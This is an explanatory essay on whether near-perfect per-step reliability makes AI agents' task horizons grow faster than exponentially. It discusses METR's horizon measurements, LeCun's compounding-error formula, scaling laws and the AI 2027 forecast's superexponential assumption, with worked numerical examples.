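# Does near-perfect per-step reliability make AI agents' task horizons grow faster than exponentially?

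## What a task horizon measures and what the argument claims

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command, reads the result, and repeats until it submits its work. Agents do better on short tasks than on long ones, and since 2025 many researchers have summarized an agent's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would take.

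A simple argument suggests that horizons could become very long rather suddenly. If an agent has a small probability of making a fatal mistake at each step, halving that probability lets it get about twice as far before it fails. As the probability approaches zero, the length of task it can finish goes to infinity. Some forecasters of AI progress have concluded from this or similar arguments that horizons will grow faster than exponentially. This reasoning often merges two claims, one about how the horizon changes as error approaches zero and one about how it changes over time.

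### How METR gets a horizon

The measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and apply it to 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster.

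METR measures a task's length by timing people. It hires professionals who average about five years of experience, gives them the same instructions the agents will get, and pays bonuses for success and speed. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, which keeps one slow worker from dominating the figure. For example, if two people take 30 minutes and two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75.

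METR leaves out failed attempts because people also fail for reasons that have little to do with the task. They get bored, have never used some tool, or quit early for a job that looks easier to get paid for. Kwa and colleagues concede that leaving out failures probably lowers the ratings of long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. The ratings also rest on few people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on the 228 tasks in its second set, TH1.1. They count about four human attempts per task, and for 29% of the tasks METR used an expert's estimate because it had no usable times.

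Human time here means the time a capable newcomer needs. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors make a few repairs in one of METR's own code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

Then the agent tries. It attempts each task several times over, about eight times in the original study and six according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its current figures. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Through the results METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. Task length goes on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling of length covers the same distance. In symbols:

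p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as t increases. METR estimates h and β separately for each agent.

If the fit gives a hypothetical agent h = 60 minutes and β = 1, the formula becomes 60/(60 + t). The agent's predicted success is then 80% on a 15-minute task, 67% at half an hour, 50% at one hour, 33% at two hours and 20% at four. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which its predicted success is 50%, is therefore one hour, and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If the curve were steeper, with β = 2, the 50% horizon would still be one hour but the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes. With β = 0.5, the 80% horizon would be less than four minutes. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter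 than the 50% horizon.

Two numbers fix the whole curve, so horizons at different success rates are not independent measurements. Thomas Kwa explains in a note for METR on the method's limits (2026) that if an agent improves only on tasks so long that it rarely completes them, its measured 80% horizon can fall, because the flatter curve that fits its new successes is also lower over the short tasks. The present tasks can't be used to measure 99% horizons, which would require about 300 highly varied tasks at every length, almost none of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every measured 99% horizon would be zero.

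Even the 50% figure is rough. Kwa estimates it at 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. According to METR's page, GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

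A task counts as long only if its parts depend on one another. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

### From agent steps to human minutes

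The argument about errors measures the horizon in steps an agent takes rather than in hours. Its clearest statement, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), defines the horizon as the number of steps at which a model's rate of finishing without a mistake drops below a threshold such as 50%. A result in steps can't be applied to METR's horizons without a way to convert steps to hours.

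The time a task takes people is presumably related to the number of actions it requires. David Rein, a co-author of the METR paper, suggested in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that one intuition for what human time captures is "the number of actions that are required to complete this task", though he called this idea mushy and hard to pin down. He estimated that agents take something like 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks, with a lot of reasoning behind each. According to METR's page, people take more actions, partly because they write code piecemeal, while an agent often writes it in one go.

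*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run actually has. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, so a long run may reflect errors rather than a demanding task. In one run the paper discusses, only two of an agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent itself. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. The paper concludes that no single step count defines a long task.

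The amount of human work each action replaces can greatly affect how long a horizon is in human time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent finishes a five-minute task in 5 actions and an eight-hour task in 40. Each action then replaces an average of one minute of human work in the first task and 12 minutes in the second, so a horizon that is 8 times longer in steps is 96 times longer in human time.

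In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, offers the simplest link between steps and METR's scale. He divides a task by the time a person would need to do it, instead of by the agent's actions, and assumes that the agent's risk of failing is the same for every minute of that time. A step is then a slice of human time, and an hour-long task can be treated as one step or as six ten-minute steps with the same result. Under this assumption, halving the risk per minute doubles the horizon in minutes at every success rate, and whatever holds for steps also holds on METR's scale.

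### Constant, shrinking and lengthening doubling times

The doubling time is the calendar time the horizon takes to double. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, and superexponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. The numbers in the table are made up, and the first doubling takes eight months in all three cases.

| Doubling time | Kind of growth | First four doublings, in months | Months until the horizon is 16 times longer |
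|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Exponential | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 |
| Shrinking | Superexponential | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 15 |
| Lengthening | Slower than exponential | 8, 12, 18, 27 | 65 |

If the first doubling takes 8 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the sum 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on never exceeds 16, so infinitely many doublings fit into 16 months. The horizon then reaches infinity at a definite date, which is called finite-time divergence, whereas under exponential growth it stays finite at every date. Divergence also happens, but later, when doubling times shrink more slowly by a fixed proportion. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total is 80 months.

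Superexponential growth makes the horizon infinite at a finite date if and only if all the doubling times add up to a finite total. If successive doublings take 8 months, then 8/2, 8/3, 8/4 and so on, each is faster than the last, but the sum 8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …) has no upper limit, so the horizon is finite at every date.

### The premises

Write e for the per-step error, the probability that the agent makes a fatal mistake at one step. The argument then runs:

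1. A task is a chain of steps, and a task that takes a person longer has proportionally more of them.
2. One uncorrected error, at any step, fails the whole task.
3. The error e is the same at every step, so the horizon is proportional to 1/e.
4. As models improve, e keeps falling steadily towards zero.
5. So horizons diverge, that is, they grow past every finite length.

At a 50% success rate, the constant in premise 3 is about 0.69, so the horizon is about 69 steps when e is 1% and about 690 when e is 0.1%. To simplify the argument and give an intuition for it, Sinha and colleagues assume that the agent does not correct its own errors and that step accuracy is constant and independent from one step to the next. They call the resulting growth hyperbolic, meaning that the horizon shoots upward as accuracy nears 100%. This curve shows how the horizon grows with accuracy, not with time.

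Line 5 therefore has two readings. The weaker one is that the horizon goes to infinity as e goes to zero, which relates the horizon to e but not to time. The stronger one is that horizons grow superexponentially in calendar time, perhaps diverging in finite time. The stronger reading needs a further claim about how e changes from year to year. Premise 4 has e falling "steadily", but that doesn't specify how, since the word fits both an error rate that halves every year and one that falls by the same number of percentage points every year.

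Some people hold the stronger reading for reasons that do not involve e. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses "inherently superexponential" for horizons that there is some reason to expect to grow faster than exponentially at some level of capability, even if AI systems do not take over much of AI research. The condition about AI research matters because AI systems that speed up that research could shorten doubling times whatever the relation between error and horizon. Kwa and colleagues give one such reason. If an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could complete, at some given success rate, every task that human experts can, its horizon at that rate would be infinite by definition, so the trend would have to bend upward at some point before such a system arrived.

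Researchers have tested these links at different times. The 2023 discussion of compounding errors concerned premise 3 and the step from it to calendar time. AI 2027, a spring 2025 forecast of rapid AI progress, led to a dispute over the stronger reading of line 5 because its model used a superexponential curve. Work since May 2025 on whether an agent's failure rate stays constant through a task bears on premise 3, and also on premise 1, since Ord's link between steps and minutes depends on a constant rate. Studies since September 2025 of whether agents accumulate errors, correct them, or reach a floor below which e does not fall bear on premises 2 and 4. The debate since December 2025 over whether a human-level agent must have an infinite horizon concerns the route to line 5 that does not depend on e. METR's measured doubling times, as they stood in 2026, directly test the stronger reading.

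## 2023: The compounding-error formula and what it implies over time

The formula linking an agent's error rate to its horizon entered the debate about language models as a reason for pessimism. On 24 March 2023, Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and Meta, argued the affirmative side in the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

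### LeCun's argument

An autoregressive large language model (LLM) writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token based on all the tokens so far, including those it wrote itself, so it can build on its mistakes.

LeCun reused the slide in later talks. The picture on it, as LeCun (2024) showed it in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, is a branching tree of all possible texts with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each time the model writes a token, there is some probability e that it steps out of the smaller tree. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

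P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e at 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is entirely correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 500 tokens, roughly a page, less than 1% of the time. LeCun wrote that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He proposed a system that predicts the results of possible actions and searches for the sequence that best meets its objective. He also wrote that the process "diverges exponentially", meaning that the text drifts away from the correct answers, not that a horizon grows without limit.

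The formula assumes that e is the same at every token and doesn't depend on what happened at earlier tokens. It also assumes that the model never corrects itself, so a text that leaves the tree of correct answers stays outside it. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who then asked whether a model might correct itself or gravitate towards the truth.

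Users of the forum LessWrong argued over both assumptions in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* and the comments below it. One user defended LeCun with the example of a chatbot that plays chess and writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't. The chatbot then treats the mistake as true, and its later moves get worse until they make no sense. If this is typical, e rises after the first mistake and the errors are not independent. Another user answered that a model that reasons in writing before it answers can reach a wrong result, detect the problem and revise it. The probability of error can then fall as the text gets longer, whereas in LeCun's formula it can only rise.

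Neither example contradicts the algebra. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the equation but asks whether it describes the systems people run, particularly those that pair a model with a checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and let the model retry. If a model can recover from errors, its success rate need not fall towards zero as the text gets longer. Researchers began measuring how often agents recover only in 2025. The rest of this section keeps both of LeCun's assumptions to see what follows from them.

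### From error rate to horizon

LeCun held e fixed and looked at what happens as the answer gets longer. The argument about horizons uses the same formula but holds the success rate fixed and looks at how long the task can be as e gets smaller. Sinha and colleagues wrote out this version in 2025, under the same two assumptions.

Let p = 1 − e be the per-step reliability. An agent completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. Its horizon H at a success rate s is the number of steps at which that probability has fallen to s, so p^H = s. Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and therefore

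H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Both logarithms are negative, so H is positive. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is very close to −e, and the formula simplifies to

H ≈ −ln(s) / e

The numerator depends only on the chosen success rate. It is 0.693 for 50%, 0.223 for 80% and 0.010 for 99%. The rest of the formula is 1/e, so when e falls, the horizon grows by the same factor at every success rate.

| Per-step reliability p | Per-step error e | 50% horizon, in steps | 80% horizon, in steps | 99% horizon, in steps |
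|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Each additional nine of per-step reliability makes the horizon about ten times longer, although the gain in reliability is ten times smaller than the one before. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds nine percentage points, while going from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds only 0.09.

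The same gain in reliability therefore lengthens the horizon by very different amounts depending on the starting point. An agent that improves from 90.0% to 90.1% per step adds less than a tenth of a step to its 50% horizon. One that improves from 99.0% to 99.1% adds about 8 steps, and one that improves from 99.8% to 99.9% adds about 347. Sinha and colleagues differentiate the formula to show that, near p = 1, a small gain Δp lengthens the horizon by about 0.693 × Δp / (1 − p)², so the effect of a fixed gain quadruples each time the remaining error halves.

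This is why a benchmark score can seem to stop improving while an agent's horizon grows quickly. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two software engineers who use coding agents. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each stretch. The second wants the agent to do the longest task it can at a tolerable error rate. Once the agent gets 99.9% of stretches right, the first engineer has little left to gain. For the second, improving to 99.99% lets the agent do tasks ten times as long.

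LeCun's defender on LessWrong found the same relationship discouraging. He wrote that halving the error rate would be "a truly outstanding feat", yet it "merely doubles" the length of text a model can write coherently. Sinha and colleagues see the doubling as a large return on a small gain in accuracy. Both descriptions are correct. How much a doubling matters depends on how often developers manage to halve the error, which can't be determined from the formula because it doesn't include time.

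Sinha and colleagues call the curve of H against p "hyperbolic", which can mislead because many people also use the word for growth that reaches infinity at a definite date.

### Four ways the error could fall

The horizon doubles each time the per-step error e halves. If e halves at a steady pace, the horizon grows exponentially, and if each halving takes less time than the last, it grows superexponentially. The horizon becomes infinite at a finite date only if e reaches zero at a finite date. These results apply to horizons measured in steps, and they also hold for horizons measured in human time if the amount of human work each step replaces stays the same.

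Consider four imaginary series of agents. Each begins with an error of 1% per step and so with a 50% horizon of 69 steps.

In the first series the error halves every 7 months, matching the doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured for horizons in 2025. The horizon therefore doubles every 7 months, which is exponential growth. After 70 months the error has halved ten times, to about 0.001%, and the horizon is about 71,000 steps, but the next doubling still takes 7 months. The error approaches zero without reaching it, so the horizon is finite at every date.

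The horizon can keep growing exponentially while accuracy improves by less and less. Sinha and colleagues work out the accuracy this requires. If the 50% horizon starts at one step and doubles in each period, per-step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%, gains of 21, 13, 8, 4 and 2 points. Near 100% accuracy, the horizon grows exponentially if developers remove the same share of the remaining errors in each period, and superexponentially if that share rises.

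In the second series the error falls linearly, by 0.1 percentage points a month. It halves from 1% to 0.5% in 5 months, then to 0.25% in another 2.5 months and to 0.125% in another 1.25. The horizon doubles with each halving, and in month 10 the error reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. This finite-time divergence is the stronger reading of the argument.

A straight-line fall in the error rate is a less modest assumption than it looks, because the last error would have to be as easy to fix as the first. Developers would remove the same number of errors every month, but that number would be a growing share of the errors that remain. It would be a tenth of them in the first month, a fifth in the sixth, and all of them in the tenth.

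Forum discussions of METR's trend contain a milder version of this argument, which is that if the chance of getting a single step right has been growing at least linearly with time, horizons should grow faster than linearly. That is true, but exponential growth is also faster than linear, so the argument does not favour superexponential growth over exponential. Accuracy also cannot keep rising linearly, because it cannot exceed 100%. Fogelson and colleagues review work on benchmarks and find that scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. The curve is close to straight in the middle, where most people look at it, and flattens near the top, where the horizon is most sensitive to accuracy.

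In the third series, the error's halving time shrinks. Suppose the first halving takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then grows superexponentially and becomes infinite in month 70, because all the halving times add up to 70 months. The growth is superexponential because the error halves faster and faster, not because of the 1/e relationship. That speed-up would need a separate explanation, such as AI systems doing more and more of the research.

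In the fourth series, suppose the error has a floor of 0.0001, or 0.01%, and the part above the floor halves every 7 months. Such a floor might exist because some tasks are ambiguous, or because some tools occasionally fail regardless of what the agent does. It keeps the horizon from ever exceeding about 6,900 steps. The table compares the four series, with the horizons rounded to three significant figures.

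| Month | Error halves every 7 months | Error falls in a straight line | Each halving takes 10% less time | Error falls to a floor of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 7 | 138 | 231 | 138 | 137 |
| 14 | 277 | infinite | 301 | 269 |
| 28 | 1,110 | infinite | 2,000 | 964 |
| 42 | 4,440 | infinite | 28,800 | 2,720 |
| 70 | 71,000 | infinite | infinite | 6,320 |

Three of the four columns are hard to tell apart for the first year or more. At 14 months their horizons are 269, 277 and 301 steps, and METR's confidence interval for a single model can span a factor of ten, so a measurement of that kind couldn't distinguish them. The floor is especially easy to miss because, after 28 months, the error in the fourth series is still seven times the floor and the horizon is only 13% shorter than it would be without one. A horizon can therefore appear to grow exponentially for years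 and later stop growing.

The horizon goes to infinity as e goes to zero in each of the first three series, but it grows superexponentially in only two. Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on how e changes over time.

### What scaling laws imply

Researchers have some theory about how errors fall from studying how models improve with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Fogelson and colleagues use these results to argue that horizons should grow exponentially. They work with effective compute, which treats better chips, algorithms and data as additional compute.

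Their starting point is the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. If a model gave a probability of 99% to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01. If it gave a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers have fitted to the losses of models of many sizes, and they have the form

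L = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is effective compute, and A and α are constants, with α between 0 and 1. The formula leaves out irreducible loss, which would remain with any amount of compute because no model can always predict what a person will write next.

In this argument, a model with a loss of L per token produces the right token with a probability of about exp(−L). If a step takes T tokens and their errors are independent, the model gets the whole step right with probability exp(−L × T). When L × T is small, the per-step error e is about L × T. Since e is proportional to the loss, it also falls as a power of compute, C^(−α). The horizon is proportional to 1/e, so it is proportional to C^α.

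If developers multiply effective compute by the same factor every year, C^α also grows by a constant factor every year, and so does the horizon. If α were 0.5, a fourfold yearly increase in compute would double the horizon every year. This is the first of the four series, in which the error halves at a steady pace.

The power law rules out the straight line, because C^(−α) stays above zero for any finite amount of compute C. Halving times could still shrink under a power law if compute grew by a larger factor each year than the year before, or if α kept rising. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that improvements in algorithms often raise α, but they treat this as equivalent to somewhat faster growth in compute. That is reasonable for a single increase, but if α rose every year while compute kept growing exponentially, each halving of the error would take less time than the last.

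The horizon could also grow more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues point out that compute has grown exponentially so far, but that companies can keep this up only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for it. If compute instead grew as a power of time, such as the cube of the number of years, the horizon would also grow as a power of time, but with a smaller exponent, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

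### Testing the argument on speed

The theory also predicts how fast horizons should grow, but that prediction is poor. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that under the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, halving the error takes about 90 times as much training compute. This corresponds to an α of about 0.15. Adding a nine of reliability, which means cutting the error to a tenth, would take about three million times as much compute.

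If the horizon doubles every 7 months, the error has to halve every 7 months. That requires effective compute to grow 90-fold in 7 months, which is about six and a half doublings, or about one a month. Over a year, effective compute would have to grow about 2,200-fold. The table gives the horizon doubling time that would follow from other rates of compute growth, using the same 90-fold figure.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Implied doubling time of the horizon |
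|---|---|
| 4-fold | 39 months |
| 10-fold | 23 months |
| 100-fold | 12 months |
| 2,200-fold | 7 months |
| 730,000-fold | 4 months |

For comparison, forum commenters on METR's trend estimate that developers' compute normally grows about fourfold a year, and perhaps tenfold during the recent expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Those estimates exclude algorithmic progress. But even if better algorithms and data turned a fourfold increase into a hundredfold one, the horizon would double only once a year.

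The theory therefore gives the right kind of curve but much too slow a rate. It could match the observed rate if agents' error fell with a larger power of compute than loss does. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 7-month doubling time requires an exponent of about 0.5, more than three times the value for loss. In an analysis mentioned by Fogelson and colleagues, Whitfill and colleagues found a power law between horizons and training compute, although they estimated some of the horizons from benchmark scores. Such a power law would support exponential growth in horizons for as long as compute grows exponentially, whatever the exponent. It would not need the derivation from token loss, but it would not explain why the relationship should hold for much larger models.

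The calculation suggests that falling token loss accounts for a small part of the growth in horizons, which matters for the choice among the four series. If it accounted for most of the growth, the scaling law would be a good reason to expect the error to keep halving at a steady pace. But nobody has shown that whatever accounts for the rest also follows a power law. It could run out, which would slow the doublings, or it could speed up.

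### Why token loss need not track agent error

An agent's error might fall much faster than its loss for several reasons, the most basic being that loss does not measure mistakes. A model incurs loss whenever it fails to predict the exact token a person wrote, even if its own choice would have been just as good, such as "big" where the person wrote "large". Fogelson and colleagues call loss an opaque measure of what a model can do, and their derivation treats it as an error rate only by assuming that irreducible loss is negligible.

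The dispute on LessWrong depended on the same point. LeCun's defender offered a second argument that doesn't use the formula (1 − e)^n. If a model's next-token probabilities differ even slightly from those of human writers, the probability of its text as human writing, relative to that of a typical human text of the same length, falls exponentially with length. The model is therefore soon continuing text unlike any in its training data. The post's author replied that this ratio would fall exponentially for almost any two processes that differ, including two people. The model doesn't need to reproduce what a particular person would have written. It only has to write something that makes sense at each point, and a small difference in probabilities may not prevent that.

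The defender's argument still has some force. Human text gives a model few examples of how to continue after its own peculiar mistakes, and he compared this to a learner who watches an expert but never sees how to recover from a bad position. He thought the dataset of errors and corrections a model would need was too large to ever exist. Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because the model practises from situations it has created itself. Sinha and colleagues note that developers can now train models with rewards alone, without the human demonstrations they used to depend on. This training directly rewards finishing the task, and it could make an agent much more reliable without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

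Errors in an agent's work are probably also very uneven. Most tokens in a long run are routine, such as the closing bracket of a command, and a few decide whether the agent is pursuing the right plan. The average loss over all tokens can barely change while the agent gets much better at the few decisions that matter, and the reverse is also possible. An agent can also use more compute while it works by reasoning longer before it acts. Fogelson and colleagues observe, citing Ord, that this has so far brought sharply diminishing returns on METR's tasks.

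These considerations weaken the link between loss and e, but not the link between e and H, which follows arithmetically from LeCun's assumptions. If those assumptions are roughly right and horizons have been doubling at a steady rate, e must have been halving at a steady rate. The open question is why e has fallen this way.

### Errors as missing skills

Forum writers have suggested an answer that does not involve token loss. They treat a task as a collection of subtasks drawn from a very large pool, and e as the share of the pool that an agent can't yet do. Tasks that take people longer contain more subtasks, so human time is a usable measure of their number, n. If an agent can do 98% of the pool, the chance that it can do every subtask in a task is 0.98^n, so it will usually fail at tasks with more than about 34 subtasks.

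The formula is the same, but e now means something different. In LeCun's version, an agent errs at random, so a second attempt at a task might succeed after the first fails. In the subtask version, an agent fails every attempt at a task that contains a subtask it can't do. METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks of around two hours look like a mixture of the two, since the agent failed some tasks every time and others only sometimes. An average success rate doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

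On this account, e falls because agents learn more subtasks as developers give them more data and practice. If e falls as a power of the amount of data, and the amount of data has grown exponentially, then e would fall exponentially over time. Manufacturing has a similar pattern. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. When production grows exponentially, as it long did for computer chips, costs also fall exponentially over time. This gives something like Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The trend over time results from the growth in production, so it would change if that growth changed.

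There is little evidence for the missing-skills account. The account depends on a power law between data and skills that its proponents have not measured, and on a way of counting data that has become harder to apply now that models learn from practice as well as text. It also has trouble explaining why the same model does better with more time to reason, since extra reasoning adds nothing to its training data. Perhaps some subtasks are at the edge of an agent's abilities, and more reasoning lets it succeed at them.

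The formula implies that the horizon will grow more slowly if training data does. Developers have used much of the text available on the internet, and further data will have to come increasingly from practice, which requires compute. Suppose that data has been growing tenfold a year and that this has produced a 7-month doubling time. If its growth fell to fourfold a year, the doubling time would lengthen to about 12 months. If it fell to 1.5-fold, roughly the yearly improvement from hardware alone, the doubling time would be about 40 months. The agent's reliability per step would still approach 100%, and its horizon would still grow without limit, but each slowdown in data growth would lengthen the doubling time.

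## March to June 2025: The AI 2027 forecast and the dispute over its superexponential curve

A forecast that extends METR's trend depends much more on the doubling time than on the last measured horizon. In their March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues illustrated this with OpenAI's o1, which had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. At one doubling every 218 days, agents would reach a horizon of one work-month, or 167 hours, about 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

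Kwa and colleagues discussed several developments that could change the slope, including agency training, in which developers use reinforcement learning to train models to take long series of actions. This training may be why horizons seemed to grow faster after 2024. It could keep growth fast, because it may lengthen horizons with less compute than training on text does. It could also be a one-time boost from the easiest improvements, in which case growth would slow again. Kwa and colleagues thought faster growth was more likely.

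The METR researchers expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, though better algorithms would partly offset the slowdown. The compute used to train the most impressive models had grown at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and the time of the paper, and it was unclear whether developers could multiply it many more times within five years. But the researchers also expected AI systems to take over a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to a one-month horizon.

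The paper's central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, assuming the slope stayed the same. The faster trend since 2024 would bring that forward to perhaps 2027, but the researchers had little confidence in a trend based on seven frontier models.

### The model behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to the story, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The exact definition requires that the company be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

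Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, a co-author of the METR paper, used two methods. The simpler one extends METR's trend. The other starts from the date when agents match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the estimated time needed to close the remaining gaps between that benchmark and real work. Lifland gave the second method more weight, but it also includes a period of horizon growth, with the same chances of each kind of growth as the first.

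Each run of the simpler simulation starts from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon that METR measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and calculates how long the horizon takes to reach the length a superhuman coder would need. It adds a few months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies' internal models are better than their released ones. The simulation draws most inputs at random from ranges the forecasters chose. The table shows their middle estimates.

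| Input or result | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon a superhuman coder needs, in working time | 10 years | 1.5 months |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that growth is superexponential | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that growth is slower than exponential | 10% | 10% |
| Median arrival of a superhuman coder by this method | August 2027 | 2027 |

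Lifland thought a six-month horizon on real work would be enough. He raised it to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and the people METR timed were new to the tasks. The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise between 7 months since 2019, 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software.

In a superexponential run, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In a run with slower growth, each takes 10% more.

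The word "exponential" is misleading here, because doubling times still shrink in calendar time in runs labelled exponential. In every run, AI systems speed up research on algorithms, by a factor that starts at about 1.1 and reaches about 8.5 for Lifland, or 5.5 for Jurkovic, when the superhuman coder arrives. The simulation measures progress in months at the 2024 pace, so as research speeds up, each calendar month adds more than one month of progress. Lifland's 45% covers only inherent superexponential growth, not this speed-up.

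### Why long doublings might be easier

Lifland and Jurkovic's main conceptual argument for the 10% rule is based on human abilities. They think one-month and two-month tasks differ less in difficulty for humans than one-day and two-day tasks do. A person who can run a one-month project has already learned to plan, divide the work and notice when something has gone wrong, and needs few new skills to run a two-month project. If the same holds for AI systems, each doubling of the horizon should require less progress than the last.

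A caption on the AI 2027 site suggests that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. The 10% rule implies a slightly smaller speedup. With 40-hour weeks and 2,000-hour years, each stretch contains between five and six doublings, and under the rule the second stretch takes about 60% as long as the first.

Lifland developed the argument later in 2025. He wrote that short tasks depend mainly on specialized knowledge, such as how a particular tool works, and that learning one tool helps little with another. Long tasks, in his account, depend mainly on repeatedly splitting up the work, trying a part, and then either moving on or revising the plan, so getting better at this cycle helps with all long tasks.

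This differs from the argument about per-step reliability, in which the error e has to halve each time the horizon doubles, whether from one hour to two or from one month to two. The formula in that argument doesn't include how hard each halving is, whereas the argument from skills implies that later halvings take less work. The forecasters therefore gave a reason to expect the third of the four imaginary series in the previous section, in which each halving of the error takes 10% less time than the one before.

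Either argument could also fail without the other. The error might halve at a steady pace, as in the first series. It might also stay fairly high while each step replaces more and more human work, in which case the horizon in human time would still grow superexponentially. Lifland and his colleagues stressed that their claim is about human time and might not hold if the horizon is counted in steps.

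The reliability formula shows a weakness in the argument from skills. If a long task repeats the same cycle of planning and checking hundreds of times, an agent has hundreds of chances to get it wrong. Even an agent that knows how to do the cycle has to do it more reliably for each further doubling of its task horizon, unless it catches most of its own mistakes.

The observation about people may also not carry over to AI. Lifland and Jurkovic pointed out that AI systems have so far relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do. They added that the rule might fail if AI systems needed a lot of training at each new task length. That seems a serious possibility, since year-long tasks take far more resources to set up and practise than hour-long ones.

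### Working the 10% rule

If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 4/0.1 = 40 months, and the first n take 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

Going from a one-hour horizon to a work-month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings. That is about 22 months under the rule and about 30 months with a constant doubling time of 4 months. The difference is modest because the horizon is still far from the point where each doubling takes almost no time. The table compares the two curves for other starting horizons, with the first doubling taking 4 months in every row.

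| Starting horizon | Doublings to reach 167 hours | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time | Months if the doubling time is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5.4 | 17 | 22 |
| 1 hour | 7.4 | 22 | 30 |
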